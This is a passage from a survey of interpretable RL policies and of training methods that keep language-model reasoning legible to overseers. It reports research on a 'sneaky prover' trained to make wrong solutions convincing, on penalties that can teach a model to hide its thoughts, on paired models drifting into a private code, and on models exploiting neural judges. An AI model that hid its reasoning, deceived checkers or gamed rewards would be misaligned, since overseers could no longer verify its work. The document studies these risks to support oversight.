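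The network may fail to learn any rules if these operations are strict from the start, so the size of δ begins at 0.1 and rises to 1 during training. Penalties push the outputs of the "and" units towards 1 or −1, and the weights of the "or" layer towards 6, 0 or −6. Otherwise the model learns from reward in the usual way, with an ordinary neural network that estimates how well the agent is doing. That network helps with training but does not help choose actions.

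After training, the procedure removes every connection that the agent's behaviour doesn't depend on, rounds the remaining weights to 6, 0 or −6, and writes each unit as a rule. If the policy chooses its actions partly at random, the rules have probabilities attached. For policies without randomness, a person can also edit a rule and translate the edited program back into the network.

Baugh and colleagues report that their model performs as well as competing black-box methods on a range of tasks. When the observations are complex, however, another network first turns them into unnamed yes-or-no facts that it defines itself. A rule such as "act if fact 3 and not fact 7" is easy to follow, but someone still has to find out what facts 3 and 7 stand for, as with the activations of any other network.

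NUDGE, described in *Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction* (2023), builds its rules from a vocabulary that people supply, so every fact in them has a name. The agent can't learn a rule that this vocabulary can't express. A trained neural policy guides which rules are selected, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the weight of each rule. In the submarine game Seaquest, one rule is to go up when oxygen is low. Another is to fire left when the submarine faces left and a visible enemy is on that side at the same depth.

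BlendRL, which Hikaru Shindo and others published in 2025, combines logical rules with a neural policy and switches between them. The neural policy helps where the rules are inadequate, but its decisions are not readable.

### Rules that choose among neural skills

Controlling every movement of a joystick with rules soon takes a large number of them. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (Emunds, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces NEXUS, a system that uses rules only to decide what the agent should try to do, and neural networks to control the movements.

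In Seaquest, the player rescues divers, shoots sharks and enemy submarines, and has to surface for air. NEXUS has a separate network, or skill, for surfacing, fighting and rescuing. At every step, the symbolic version applies these rules in order:

1. If oxygen is low or the submarine is full of divers, surface.
2. Otherwise, if an enemy is close, fight.
3. Otherwise, if a diver is available, rescue the diver.
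4. Otherwise, fight.

Each skill trains on its own reward. For example, the surfacing skill receives 0.1 when the oxygen refills, while the fighting skill receives 1 when the score rises and −1 when the player loses a life. All the skills learn from the same games, so the surfacing skill can improve while the fighting skill is in control.

A second version, which Emunds and colleagues call neuro-symbolic, lets several conditions hold at once. The rules decide which skills are allowed, and a network chooses the one with the highest estimated return:

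chosen skill = the allowed skill k that maximises Q(s, k).

When the researchers replaced this network with a random choice among the allowed skills, performance dropped noticeably. A person can therefore read which skills the agent was allowed to use, but not why it preferred one of them. A third, neural version has no rules and leaves the whole choice to a network.

To measure readability, Emunds and colleagues counted the rules, the conditions they contain (called predicates), and the average number of checks per decision.

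| Seaquest policy | Rules | Predicates | Checks per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| NUDGE | 16 | 46 | 23.56 |
| NEXUS, symbolic | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| NEXUS, neuro-symbolic | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |

The symbolic version's figure is the average over its four rules, which take 1, 3, 4 and 4 checks to reach. NUDGE's first rule takes 1 check and its last takes all 46. Both averages treat every rule as equally likely to apply, so the averages in actual play could be quite different.

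More importantly, NUDGE's rules choose individual actions such as moving and firing, while NEXUS's rules only select a skill and then hand control to a network with three layers of 64 units. The count excludes the thousands of weights in these networks. Emunds and colleagues acknowledge this limit and claim only to explain why the agent selects a skill and what that skill was trained to achieve. They did not test human readers, so there is no direct evidence that people can predict a NEXUS agent's behaviour better than a NUDGE agent's.

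The agent also did not learn the rules. GPT-4o drafted them and most of the skill rewards from the game's manual and a description of the available information, and the researchers then revised the drafts considerably. For Seaquest, they dropped one of four proposed skills, changed the rewards for the other three, set the distance at which an enemy counts as close, and reordered the rules. For Crafter, a survival game in the style of Minecraft, they wrote all the rewards by hand. The symbolic layer of NEXUS is therefore an imposed representation, and whatever the agent learned from experience is in the opaque skills.

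### Scores on original and simplified games

Emunds and colleagues compared NEXUS with PPO and PQN, two standard methods for training neural agents, over six training runs. They also tested simplified games. Quentin Delfosse and others had found in 2025 that many neural agents do much worse when a game becomes easier, for example when Seaquest has no enemies. The simplified version of Kangaroo, a game where a mother kangaroo climbs platforms to reach her child, removes all threats.

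Each table cell gives the average points, followed by the number of divers collected in Seaquest or the share of the level completed in Kangaroo. Shares above 100 percent presumably mean the agent continued into another level. The scores for SCoBots, the agents with a layer of named relations between objects, come from earlier publications.

| Agent | Seaquest | Seaquest, no enemies | Kangaroo | Kangaroo, no threats |
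|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 915 / 6.7 | 0 / 4.7 | 550 / 33% | 150 / 33% |
| PQN | 1,361 / 4.8 | 0 / 4.0 | 950 / 47% | 339 / 41% |
| NEXUS, neural | 2,101 / 9.2 | 0 / 6.7 | 1,889 / 71% | 551 / 59% |
| NEXUS, symbolic | 2,229 / 12.4 | 9,417 / 41.0 | 1,030 / 84% | 449 / 52% |
| NEXUS, neuro-symbolic | 2,186 / 10.8 | 2,483 / 15.3 | 909 / 86% | 675 / 72% |
| NUDGE | 47 / 4.1 | 113 / 7.3 | 1,522 / 110% | 1,967 / 102% |
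| BlendRL | 2,139 / 15.8 | 24,756 / 55.6 | 1,956 / 102% | 1,944 / 118% |
| SCoBots | 1,055 / – | 0 / – | 2,777 / – | 0 / – |

On the standard games, the versions of NEXUS with rules generally scored at least as many points as the neural agents and got further with the task described in the manual. PPO and PQN had mostly learned to shoot enemies in Seaquest and to deal with threats in Kangaroo, because that earned points. With no enemies in Seaquest, PPO and PQN scored nothing.

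The neural version of NEXUS also scored zero there, although its skills were trained on the same rewards, so much of the symbolic version's success must come from its rules. With no enemy nearby, the second rule never applies and the agent goes after divers. The benefit was less clear in Kangaroo, where the symbolic version completed 84 percent of the standard level but only 52 percent of the one without threats, which should have been easier.

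BlendRL did better than NEXUS on most of these measures, but its results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 29,438 on its score of 24,756 points. Emunds and colleagues attribute much of the success of NUDGE and BlendRL on simplified games to detailed hand-written rules, such as when to aim and fire. SCoBots scored zero on both simplified games, so readable policies are not necessarily robust.

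NUDGE's 16-rule policy was longer than NEXUS's and played standard Seaquest far worse, scoring 47. Comparing their rule counts therefore doesn't show how many rules an action-level policy would need to play as well as NEXUS.

Emunds and colleagues trained the agents for a billion frames in Crafter, compared with 200 million for the Atari games. NEXUS learned all five skills, while PQN learned only some of them. When the researchers removed the need to drink, all versions of NEXUS did as well as before or better.

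The neural agents might have done worse because they lacked the extra information in the skill rewards. Emunds and colleagues tested this in the Atari games by adding those rewards to PQN's training in three ways. PQN then learned individual behaviours, such as surfacing, but failed to combine them and remained far behind NEXUS. Dividing the agent into skills evidently helped in a way that the extra rewards alone did not.

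All these agents received the positions of objects directly from the game. To test a less reliable source, the researchers made 10 percent of detections fail and added small random errors to the rest. In Seaquest, every agent did much worse when these errors appeared only after training, but NEXUS lost little if it had trained with them. In Kangaroo, the errors sometimes improved scores, perhaps because they led the agents to explore more.

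### Rules that are too long to read

A person can trace a single decision through even a very large tree. The half-cheetah tree has 9,757 nodes, including 4,879 endpoints if every comparison has two outcomes. If it were perfectly balanced, each decision would take about 12 comparisons. But to predict the robot's general behavior, or the effect of changing a comparison near the top, a reader would have to consider thousands of endpoints together. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes this point about VIPER's deep trees, which fail Lipton's test of simulatability.

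Much smaller policies can be hard to read too. Emunds and colleagues print a SCoBots tree for Pong that is more than a page long. Some of its comparisons subtract the ball's horizontal position from the player's vertical position, a quantity with no obvious meaning. Others lead to the same action whether they are true or false. They also print a policy from a system called INSIGHT, which scores each move with a long formula. A typical term is the product of the opponent's height at two different moments and a coefficient such as 0.28. Every symbol in these policies is clearly defined, but the reader learns very little about how the agent plays.

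Rules that choose between skills are shorter than rules that choose individual actions because they leave out how each skill is carried out. Whether this helps depends on what an overseer needs to know. The rules of NEXUS can explain why a submarine abandoned a diver, for example because its oxygen was low, but not why it ran into a shark on the way up.

### Symbolic models of the game

A short rule can also be wrong. Dillies, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model*, looked for readable rules that describe a game instead of an agent. Their method, COMET, uses symbolic regression, which searches for a simple formula that fits a set of data. It first finds the parts of the game's memory that determine where objects appear, such as

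ball's height = m₁ − 14,

where m₁ is a number in the memory. It then looks for a formula that predicts how m₁ changes, and might find that the game adds a second number, m₂, at every step. A language model receives these formulas and suggests names for the numbers. In this case it correctly identified m₂ as the ball's vertical speed.

The researchers applied COMET to about 8,000 steps of human play in Pong and in Freeway, where a chicken crosses a road. Most of the formulas were correct, including those for the different speeds of the cars. But in the Pong model, the opponent's paddle moves at the ball's vertical speed. The game moves the paddle towards the ball, which usually produces the same motion. The search selected the wrong formula because it was simpler. In Freeway, one formula included a number that stays constant until the game ends and has no effect on the cars' speed.

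Dillies and colleagues found such errors by changing values in the game's memory and observing the result, and they plan to make these interventions part of the method. COMET in its present form suits simulators, because an agent that learns from a camera has no access to such memory. It also recovers how the game works rather than what an agent has learned about it.

### How much readability costs

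In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people often assume a trade-off between accuracy and readability without checking whether there is one. For important decisions, she recommended using models that people can read, rather than adding explanations to opaque models afterwards. Her argument is strongest for data whose features already have a meaning, such as a person's age or number of previous arrests.

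The best results in reinforcement learning also come from agents whose inputs already describe objects or their motion. VIPER's trees matched neural networks at Pong and at balancing a pole when they received positions and speeds as numbers. NEXUS received a list of objects. The claim that policies can be readable without performing worse is well supported for small tasks of this kind.

The recovery of readable policies is less well supported for agents that learn from raw experience, because pixels and sensor readings are not meaningful features. Something has to turn them into objects first, usually another neural network. The readable policy then covers only the step from objects to actions. Neural DNF-MT can learn both steps together, but the facts it learns have no names.

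Good readable policies are also hard to learn from experience alone, even where they exist. A single comparison can balance the pole, yet an earlier method that trained trees directly on reward reached only 104 of 200 points after 200,000 games. VIPER found this solution by imitating a network that had already learned the task. Koul and colleagues likewise could not train good finite-state machines for Atari games from scratch. In these cases the readable policy earned nearly as much reward as the opaque one, but researchers had to train the opaque one first.

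The two neural agents that NEXUS outperformed, PPO and PQN, scored 915 and 1,361 points in Seaquest. The recurrent networks that Danesh and colleagues analysed had scored 2,580, more than any version of NEXUS on the standard game. The scores are not strictly comparable, because those networks played a version without randomness and saw images. Still, the scores suggest that a neural agent can do considerably better than PPO and PQN, and that comparing NEXUS with a stronger agent might reveal a performance gap. The machines extracted from the Breakout and Space Invaders networks already show such a gap, reaching at best 55 and 79 percent of the original networks' scores.

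## Training agents to stay readable

Concept layers, sparse connections and rules change how an agent is built. Developers can also keep an ordinary network and change its training so that readable reasoning earns more reward. Most of this research concerns language models, whose written reasoning starts out in human language, so training only has to keep it readable.

### A penalty for moving away

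The simplest method is one that DeepSeek used with R1-Zero, a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is usually the model's own version from before reward training. Training then maximises

expected reward − β · D(π ‖ π_ref),

where π is the model in training, π_ref is the reference, D is the KL divergence and β sets the strength of the penalty. Staying close to a reference that learned from human text should keep the model readable.

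Unlike Sullivan and Koller's drift score, the penalty gives weight to what the trained model writes, so it is better suited to readability. A model that writes gibberish half of the time has a low drift score but a large divergence in this direction, because the reference would almost never write that gibberish. The model that settles on one of two common ways to solve an equation diverges by only about 0.69 nats, compared with a drift score of 2.76. But this measure penalizes an unusual sentence equally whether it is clear or obscure.

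In *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Jiao, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested two strengths of this penalty while training a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on competition mathematics. With β at 0.001, the penalty made almost no difference. With β at 0.1, the reference model could predict the trained model's reasoning more easily, but the share of problems solved in at least one of four attempts fell from 55.6 to 50.2 percent. One would expect this kind of trade-off from Sullivan and Koller's theorem that limiting drift limits reward.

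### A reward for keeping to one language

DeepSeek targeted a single symptom when it trained R1. It added this term to the reward:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the chain of thought.

*DeepSeek-R1* rewards a chain of thought for the share of its words that are in the right language, so one with 180 of its 200 words in that language earns 0.9. The paper describes the result as more readable and reports a slight loss of performance in coding but not in mathematics.

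DeepSeek also began R1's training with thousands of examples of conversational, human-style reasoning. After this stage, the model solved 59.0 percent of the AIME problems, compared with 77.9 percent for R1-Zero, which had no such examples. DeepSeek blames the lower score on the small number of examples. Later training stages raised it to 79.8 percent. On problems from a Chinese high-school olympiad, however, R1 solved 78.8 percent and R1-Zero 88.1 percent. The two models differ in too many ways to attribute this gap to readability.

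In *Think Natively* (2025), a language-consistency reward lowered a small model's accuracy but kept it from answering every question in English, as it did when the reward was removed.

Counting words is a crude measure of readability. It penalises mixed-language reasoning that a bilingual reader can follow, and it gives a full score to English sentences whose words have lost their usual meaning. A neural network trained to judge clarity could score such cases more accurately, but DeepSeek avoided neural judges for reasoning tasks because models learn to exploit them during long training runs.

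### Reasoning that a weaker model can continue

In *Tandem Training for Language Models*, West, Anderson and colleagues (2025) proposed a method that counts a model's reasoning as intelligible to a weaker model if the weaker one can take over at random points without ruining the solution. The method doesn't require anyone to define clear writing. The idea came from chess agents that Karim Hamade and others trained in 2024 to win alongside weaker partners.

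West and colleagues began with a Llama-2 model that had learned an odd notation from training on the GSM8K word problems. It repeated each calculation in double angle brackets. They paired it with a weaker Llama-2 model that did not use the notation. The two wrote solutions together, but only the stronger one learned from the results. Within 20 updates, the share of its answers containing the notation fell from 99 percent to zero. Its accuracy fell from 39 to 33 percent, still above the partner's 24. When the same model trained without a partner, it kept the notation, and its accuracy fell by a similar amount with further training. Training with the partner seems to have removed the notation, while the simple training algorithm probably caused much of the drop in accuracy.

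Jiao and colleagues applied the idea to the kind of reward training that produces modern reasoning models. They made two copies of the Qwen model and froze one to serve as the partner. Training then repeats four steps.

1. Both models receive a problem, and a coin toss decides which one starts writing.
2. At every word boundary, another coin toss decides which model continues. Formulas can run on for a long time without a new word, so there is also a toss after 32 tokens without one.
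3. A program checks the final answer and gives the whole solution a reward of 1 or 0.
4. After eight solutions to the same problem, the algorithm compares their rewards and updates the trained model, using only the tokens that this model wrote.

The researchers chose words over sentences because a model could keep control of a sentence by never finishing it. Leaving out some standard technical terms, the loss is

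loss = −E[ Σ Aₜ · ln π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ], summed over the trained model's own tokens.

Here x is the problem, yₜ is the token at position t, and Aₜ is the advantage, calculated within each group of solutions as in DeepSeek's training. Ordinary training uses the same formula, but with solutions the model wrote alone.

Suppose a model can set out a solution in two ways and, working alone, always finishes both correctly. Its partner continues the first successfully 90 percent of the time and the second 40 percent. Ordinary training rewards both equally, but tandem training reinforces the first more often.

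After training, Jiao and colleagues tested each model both alone and alternating with the frozen partner, one reasoning step at a time. The table gives averages over four sets of competition problems. A problem counts as solved if at least one of four attempts succeeds. The last column gives the average surprisal per token, under the partner model, of the reasoning that the trained model wrote alone.

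| Training | Solved alone | Solved with partner | Share kept | Partner's surprise (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, best version (step 200) | 55.6% | 52.4% | 94.3% | 0.129 |
| Ordinary, step 120 | 53.1% | 50.6% | 95.2% | 0.114 |
| Penalty, β = 0.001 | 55.2% | 52.1% | 94.3% | 0.131 |
| Penalty, β = 0.1 | 50.2% | 49.2% | 98.0% | 0.114 |
| Tandem (step 120) | 54.9% | 54.7% | 99.8% | 0.118 |

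The tandem-trained model scored about as well alone as the best ordinary one, with a difference well within the standard error of about 2 points. Its score barely dropped when its partner wrote half of the steps. Its lead over ordinary training in joint work was small, but statistically significant in paired tests on three of the four problem sets. Tandem training took 9.4 hours to reach the chosen version, compared with 7.8 for ordinary training, because both models have to run at every step.

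### Two measures of legibility

Jiao and colleagues measured legibility to the partner in two ways. One compares how often the two models use each token, regardless of order. If p and q are the two sets of frequencies and m is their average, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

½ D(p ‖ m) + ½ D(q ‖ m).

The measured difference between the model's token frequencies and its partner's was 37 percent lower after tandem training than after ordinary training. Of the tokens whose use ordinary training had changed most, 91 percent moved back towards the partner's usage under tandem training.

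The changes were mild. Ordinary training had made the model use more headings, bold labels and horizontal rules, whereas tandem training favoured phrases that connect one step to the next. Connecting phrases probably help a reader, but headings don't make text unreadable, so part of the divergence reflects a formatting habit.

The table's last column shows the other measure, surprise, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the partner gave each token after reading everything before it. Average surprise fell by 8.6 percent, from 0.129 to 0.118 nats, with no change on the AIME problems. Most of the improvement came at the start of steps that make sense only given the earlier text, such as "So L=3 works."

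A surprise of 0.129 nats corresponds to a perplexity of 1.14, so the partner could already predict the ordinary model's reasoning very well. Tandem training reduced the perplexity to 1.13. Stopping ordinary training at step 120 gave an even lower surprise, but that version solved fewer problems. The experiment shows that tandem training can make reasoning easier to continue without a clear loss of accuracy. It doesn't test whether the method would prevent severe drift, because the ordinary model drifted little.

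### Solutions that a weaker model can check

Often a reader only needs to tell whether a solution is right, not continue it. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, first trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics with a reward for correct answers alone. The model became accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate. Their accuracy fell most on problems the model could not reliably solve, where checking matters most.

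Their alternative trains two models in alternating phases. A small model, the verifier, learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. A larger model, the prover, then learns to write convincing solutions that are correct in its "helpful" role and incorrect in its "sneaky" role. The next verifier trains on solutions from both roles, so it learns to catch errors that the previous one missed.

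The most successful reward used V′, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score of the solutions in its batch:

- V′ if V′ is positive and the answer suits the role;
- −V′ if V′ is positive and the answer does not suit the role;
- −1 if V′ is zero or negative.

A correct solution that the verifier scores as less convincing than average therefore earns −1, the same as an unconvincing wrong one. This heavily penalizes unconvincing presentation, which may be one reason accuracy suffers.

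By the end of training, people could judge the helpful prover's solutions about as well as the starting model's, although the prover had become much more accurate. It was still less accurate than the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax". A later paper on the method reports a loss of 20 percentage points, with the helpful prover at 60 percent accuracy and the model trained only for correctness at 80 percent.

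These results are the best evidence that readability to a small model can carry over to people, because human judges took part. The transfer worked when the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power, but with a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions were hard to read. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but also hard to read. Poor settings may explain some of this, but evidently a developer can't use just any weaker model in place of a person.

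The training also produces a "sneaky prover", a model good at writing subtly wrong solutions. People became worse at spotting its errors over successive rounds, although Kirchner and colleagues warn that this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

### Solving first and explaining afterwards

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that they had overstated the tax, because the model had to use the same text for its reasoning and its proof. They suggested letting one model reason freely and training another to turn that reasoning into a readable proof.

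In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) trained a solver for correctness, froze it, and trained a "translator" to rewrite its solutions so that a smaller verifier could check them. The translator has to keep the solver's final answer, and a "sneaky" version tries to make wrong answers convincing. On school mathematics, accuracy was 57.0 percent for the solver, 56.9 percent for the translated solutions, and 22.3 percent for their version of the original prover-verifier method.

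That comparison probably exaggerates the benefit. The loss from the original method is far larger than the one Kirchner and colleagues found, and Kim and Lee say that their prover may have performed worse because it could not reason before writing its proof. They observed that the translated solutions became shorter and more structured, which is encouraging, but they did not test human readers, so this does not show that people can check the solutions better.

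### Readable to whom?

A model trained with a frozen partner shifts towards the partner's language, whatever that language is. West and colleagues paired their English-speaking model with a partner prompted in Serbian, and within 50 updates the model had switched to Serbian. This made it easier for its partner to follow but harder for an English-speaking overseer. Tandem training therefore makes a model easier for people to follow only if the partner writes as people do. Jiao's partner came close, because it had learned from human text and stayed frozen, so the pair could not drift together as Lazaridou's speakers and listeners did. West and colleagues mention training both models as a possible extension, but warn that the models might then need extra constraints to stop them developing a private code.

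Joint success also does not prove that the partner understood anything. Jiao and colleagues point out that the partner may have corrected the trained model's mistakes or solved part of the problem on its own. They did not test human readers, and they say that good stand-ins for people of a given skill level do not yet exist outside chess-like settings.

Some evidence suggests that text one model can continue is also easier for another to check. Roytburg and colleagues gave two small models progressively longer parts of about 84,000 reasoning traces from 12 open models, and measured how often the small models reached the right answer. In mathematics and logic, the traces that helped the small models more also tended to be easier for weak monitors to verify. This tendency was weaker when the reasoning depended on facts. The monitors were also language models, so the result supports automated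 oversight more than human reading.

The same study suggests that traces will not become more readable simply because models improve. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 models, but its traces ranked eleventh for usefulness to the small models. Across all 12, accuracy and usefulness were negatively correlated (−0.39). Kimi-K2-Thinking was an exception, ranking among the four most accurate models and first for usefulness. Its traces were long and repetitive, which may help a weak model but would slow down a human reader.

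### Legible and faithful reasoning

Reasoning is legible if a reader can follow and check it, and faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. Kirchner and colleagues distinguish the two and claim only legibility. Legibility is often enough for a school mathematics problem, because a valid proof establishes the answer no matter who wrote it or how. But when a model gives a recommendation or a plan, an overseer usually also wants to know why the model chose it, and cannot learn this from a persuasive justification written afterwards.

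The translator's text can be readable without reflecting how the solver reached its answer. Kim and Lee call a translation "faithful" if it ends with the same answer as the solver's text, as 99.8 percent did. By that standard, a translator could replace the solver's method with a different proof and still count as perfectly faithful. Its output is a readable account imposed on the answer, much like a decision tree that copies a network's actions.

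Tandem training may do a little more for faithfulness. The partner has no access to the trained model's activations, so any intermediate result that the partner needs and can't work out alone has to appear in the text. But the partner receives the same problem, including any hint in it, and the trained model isn't rewarded for stating that it used the hint. Nobody appears to have tested whether tandem-trained reasoning is more faithful.

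Penalising a model for unwanted thoughts in its written reasoning can also teach it to hide them. Kirchner and colleagues give this as a reason to leave the reasoning alone and train a separate translator. This protects the original reasoning from that pressure but leaves it as hard to read as before, and an overseer would still need to examine it. Tandem training doesn't penalise particular thoughts, because its reward depends only on the final answer. However, it still changes what the model writes, and so far the only evidence that this is harmless comes from mathematics problems in which the model had nothing to conceal.

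If an agent doesn't produce text, a frozen partner can take over moves instead, as in the chess experiments. The agent then learns to reach positions that a weaker player can handle. People may find such play easier to follow, but the reward does not make the activations behind it more readable.
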